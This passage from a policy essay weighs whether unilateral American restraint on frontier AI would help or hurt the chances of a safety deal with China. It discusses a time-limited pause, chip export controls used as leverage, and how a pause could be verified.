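The decision rule leaves out how acting alone changes the chance of an agreement. Suppose a deal with China would remove 10 points of risk. If American restraint makes the deal 20 percentage points more likely, that adds 2 points to the benefits of acting alone. If it makes the deal 20 points less likely, that adds 2 points to the costs. Neither effect would change the dove's answer or the hawk's, but either could matter a lot to someone in between.

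Experts disagree about whether one country's restraint encourages others to follow. Lifland thinks a pause would show China that Washington is serious. On climate, Sunstein thinks domestic regulation probably encourages other countries to act, though he offers no evidence in his essay and allows that holding back on regulation might sometimes be the better bargaining strategy. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes furthest, arguing that credible American restraint would immediately remove China's own reason to accelerate, and that China would certainly join a moratorium if the alternative were nuclear war. "Certainly" is far too strong, because China could also want AI for economic growth or see the pause as a chance to get ahead.

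In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Tighter limits on chips would be an obvious way to throttle China. On this view, the United States shouldn't restrain itself unilaterally when it could trade that restraint for China's.

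The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. If America paused briefly, with a set end date, it could still threaten to resume, and it could keep its export controls in place throughout. A permanent unilateral cap would leave China little reason to negotiate, because China would have what it wanted before the talks began.

China also has to believe that the pause is real. A comment on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that a halt announced by one company or country isn't credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. American companies could keep working in secret, or Beijing could suspect that they were. Amodei wants the law to require outside evaluators inside those companies, and they could help if China trusted them. If it didn't, China might want its own inspectors, whom American companies would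 hardly welcome.

The American and Chinese governments have started with an easier form of cooperation than limits on capability. Before their AI dialogue in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to explore pacing, define urgent safety concerns and share research. Amodei praises the White House for taking steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The White House took those steps without first capping American developers, so not every kind of cooperation depends on a unilateral limit. But a hotline only requires the two countries to share information, not to give up any capability.
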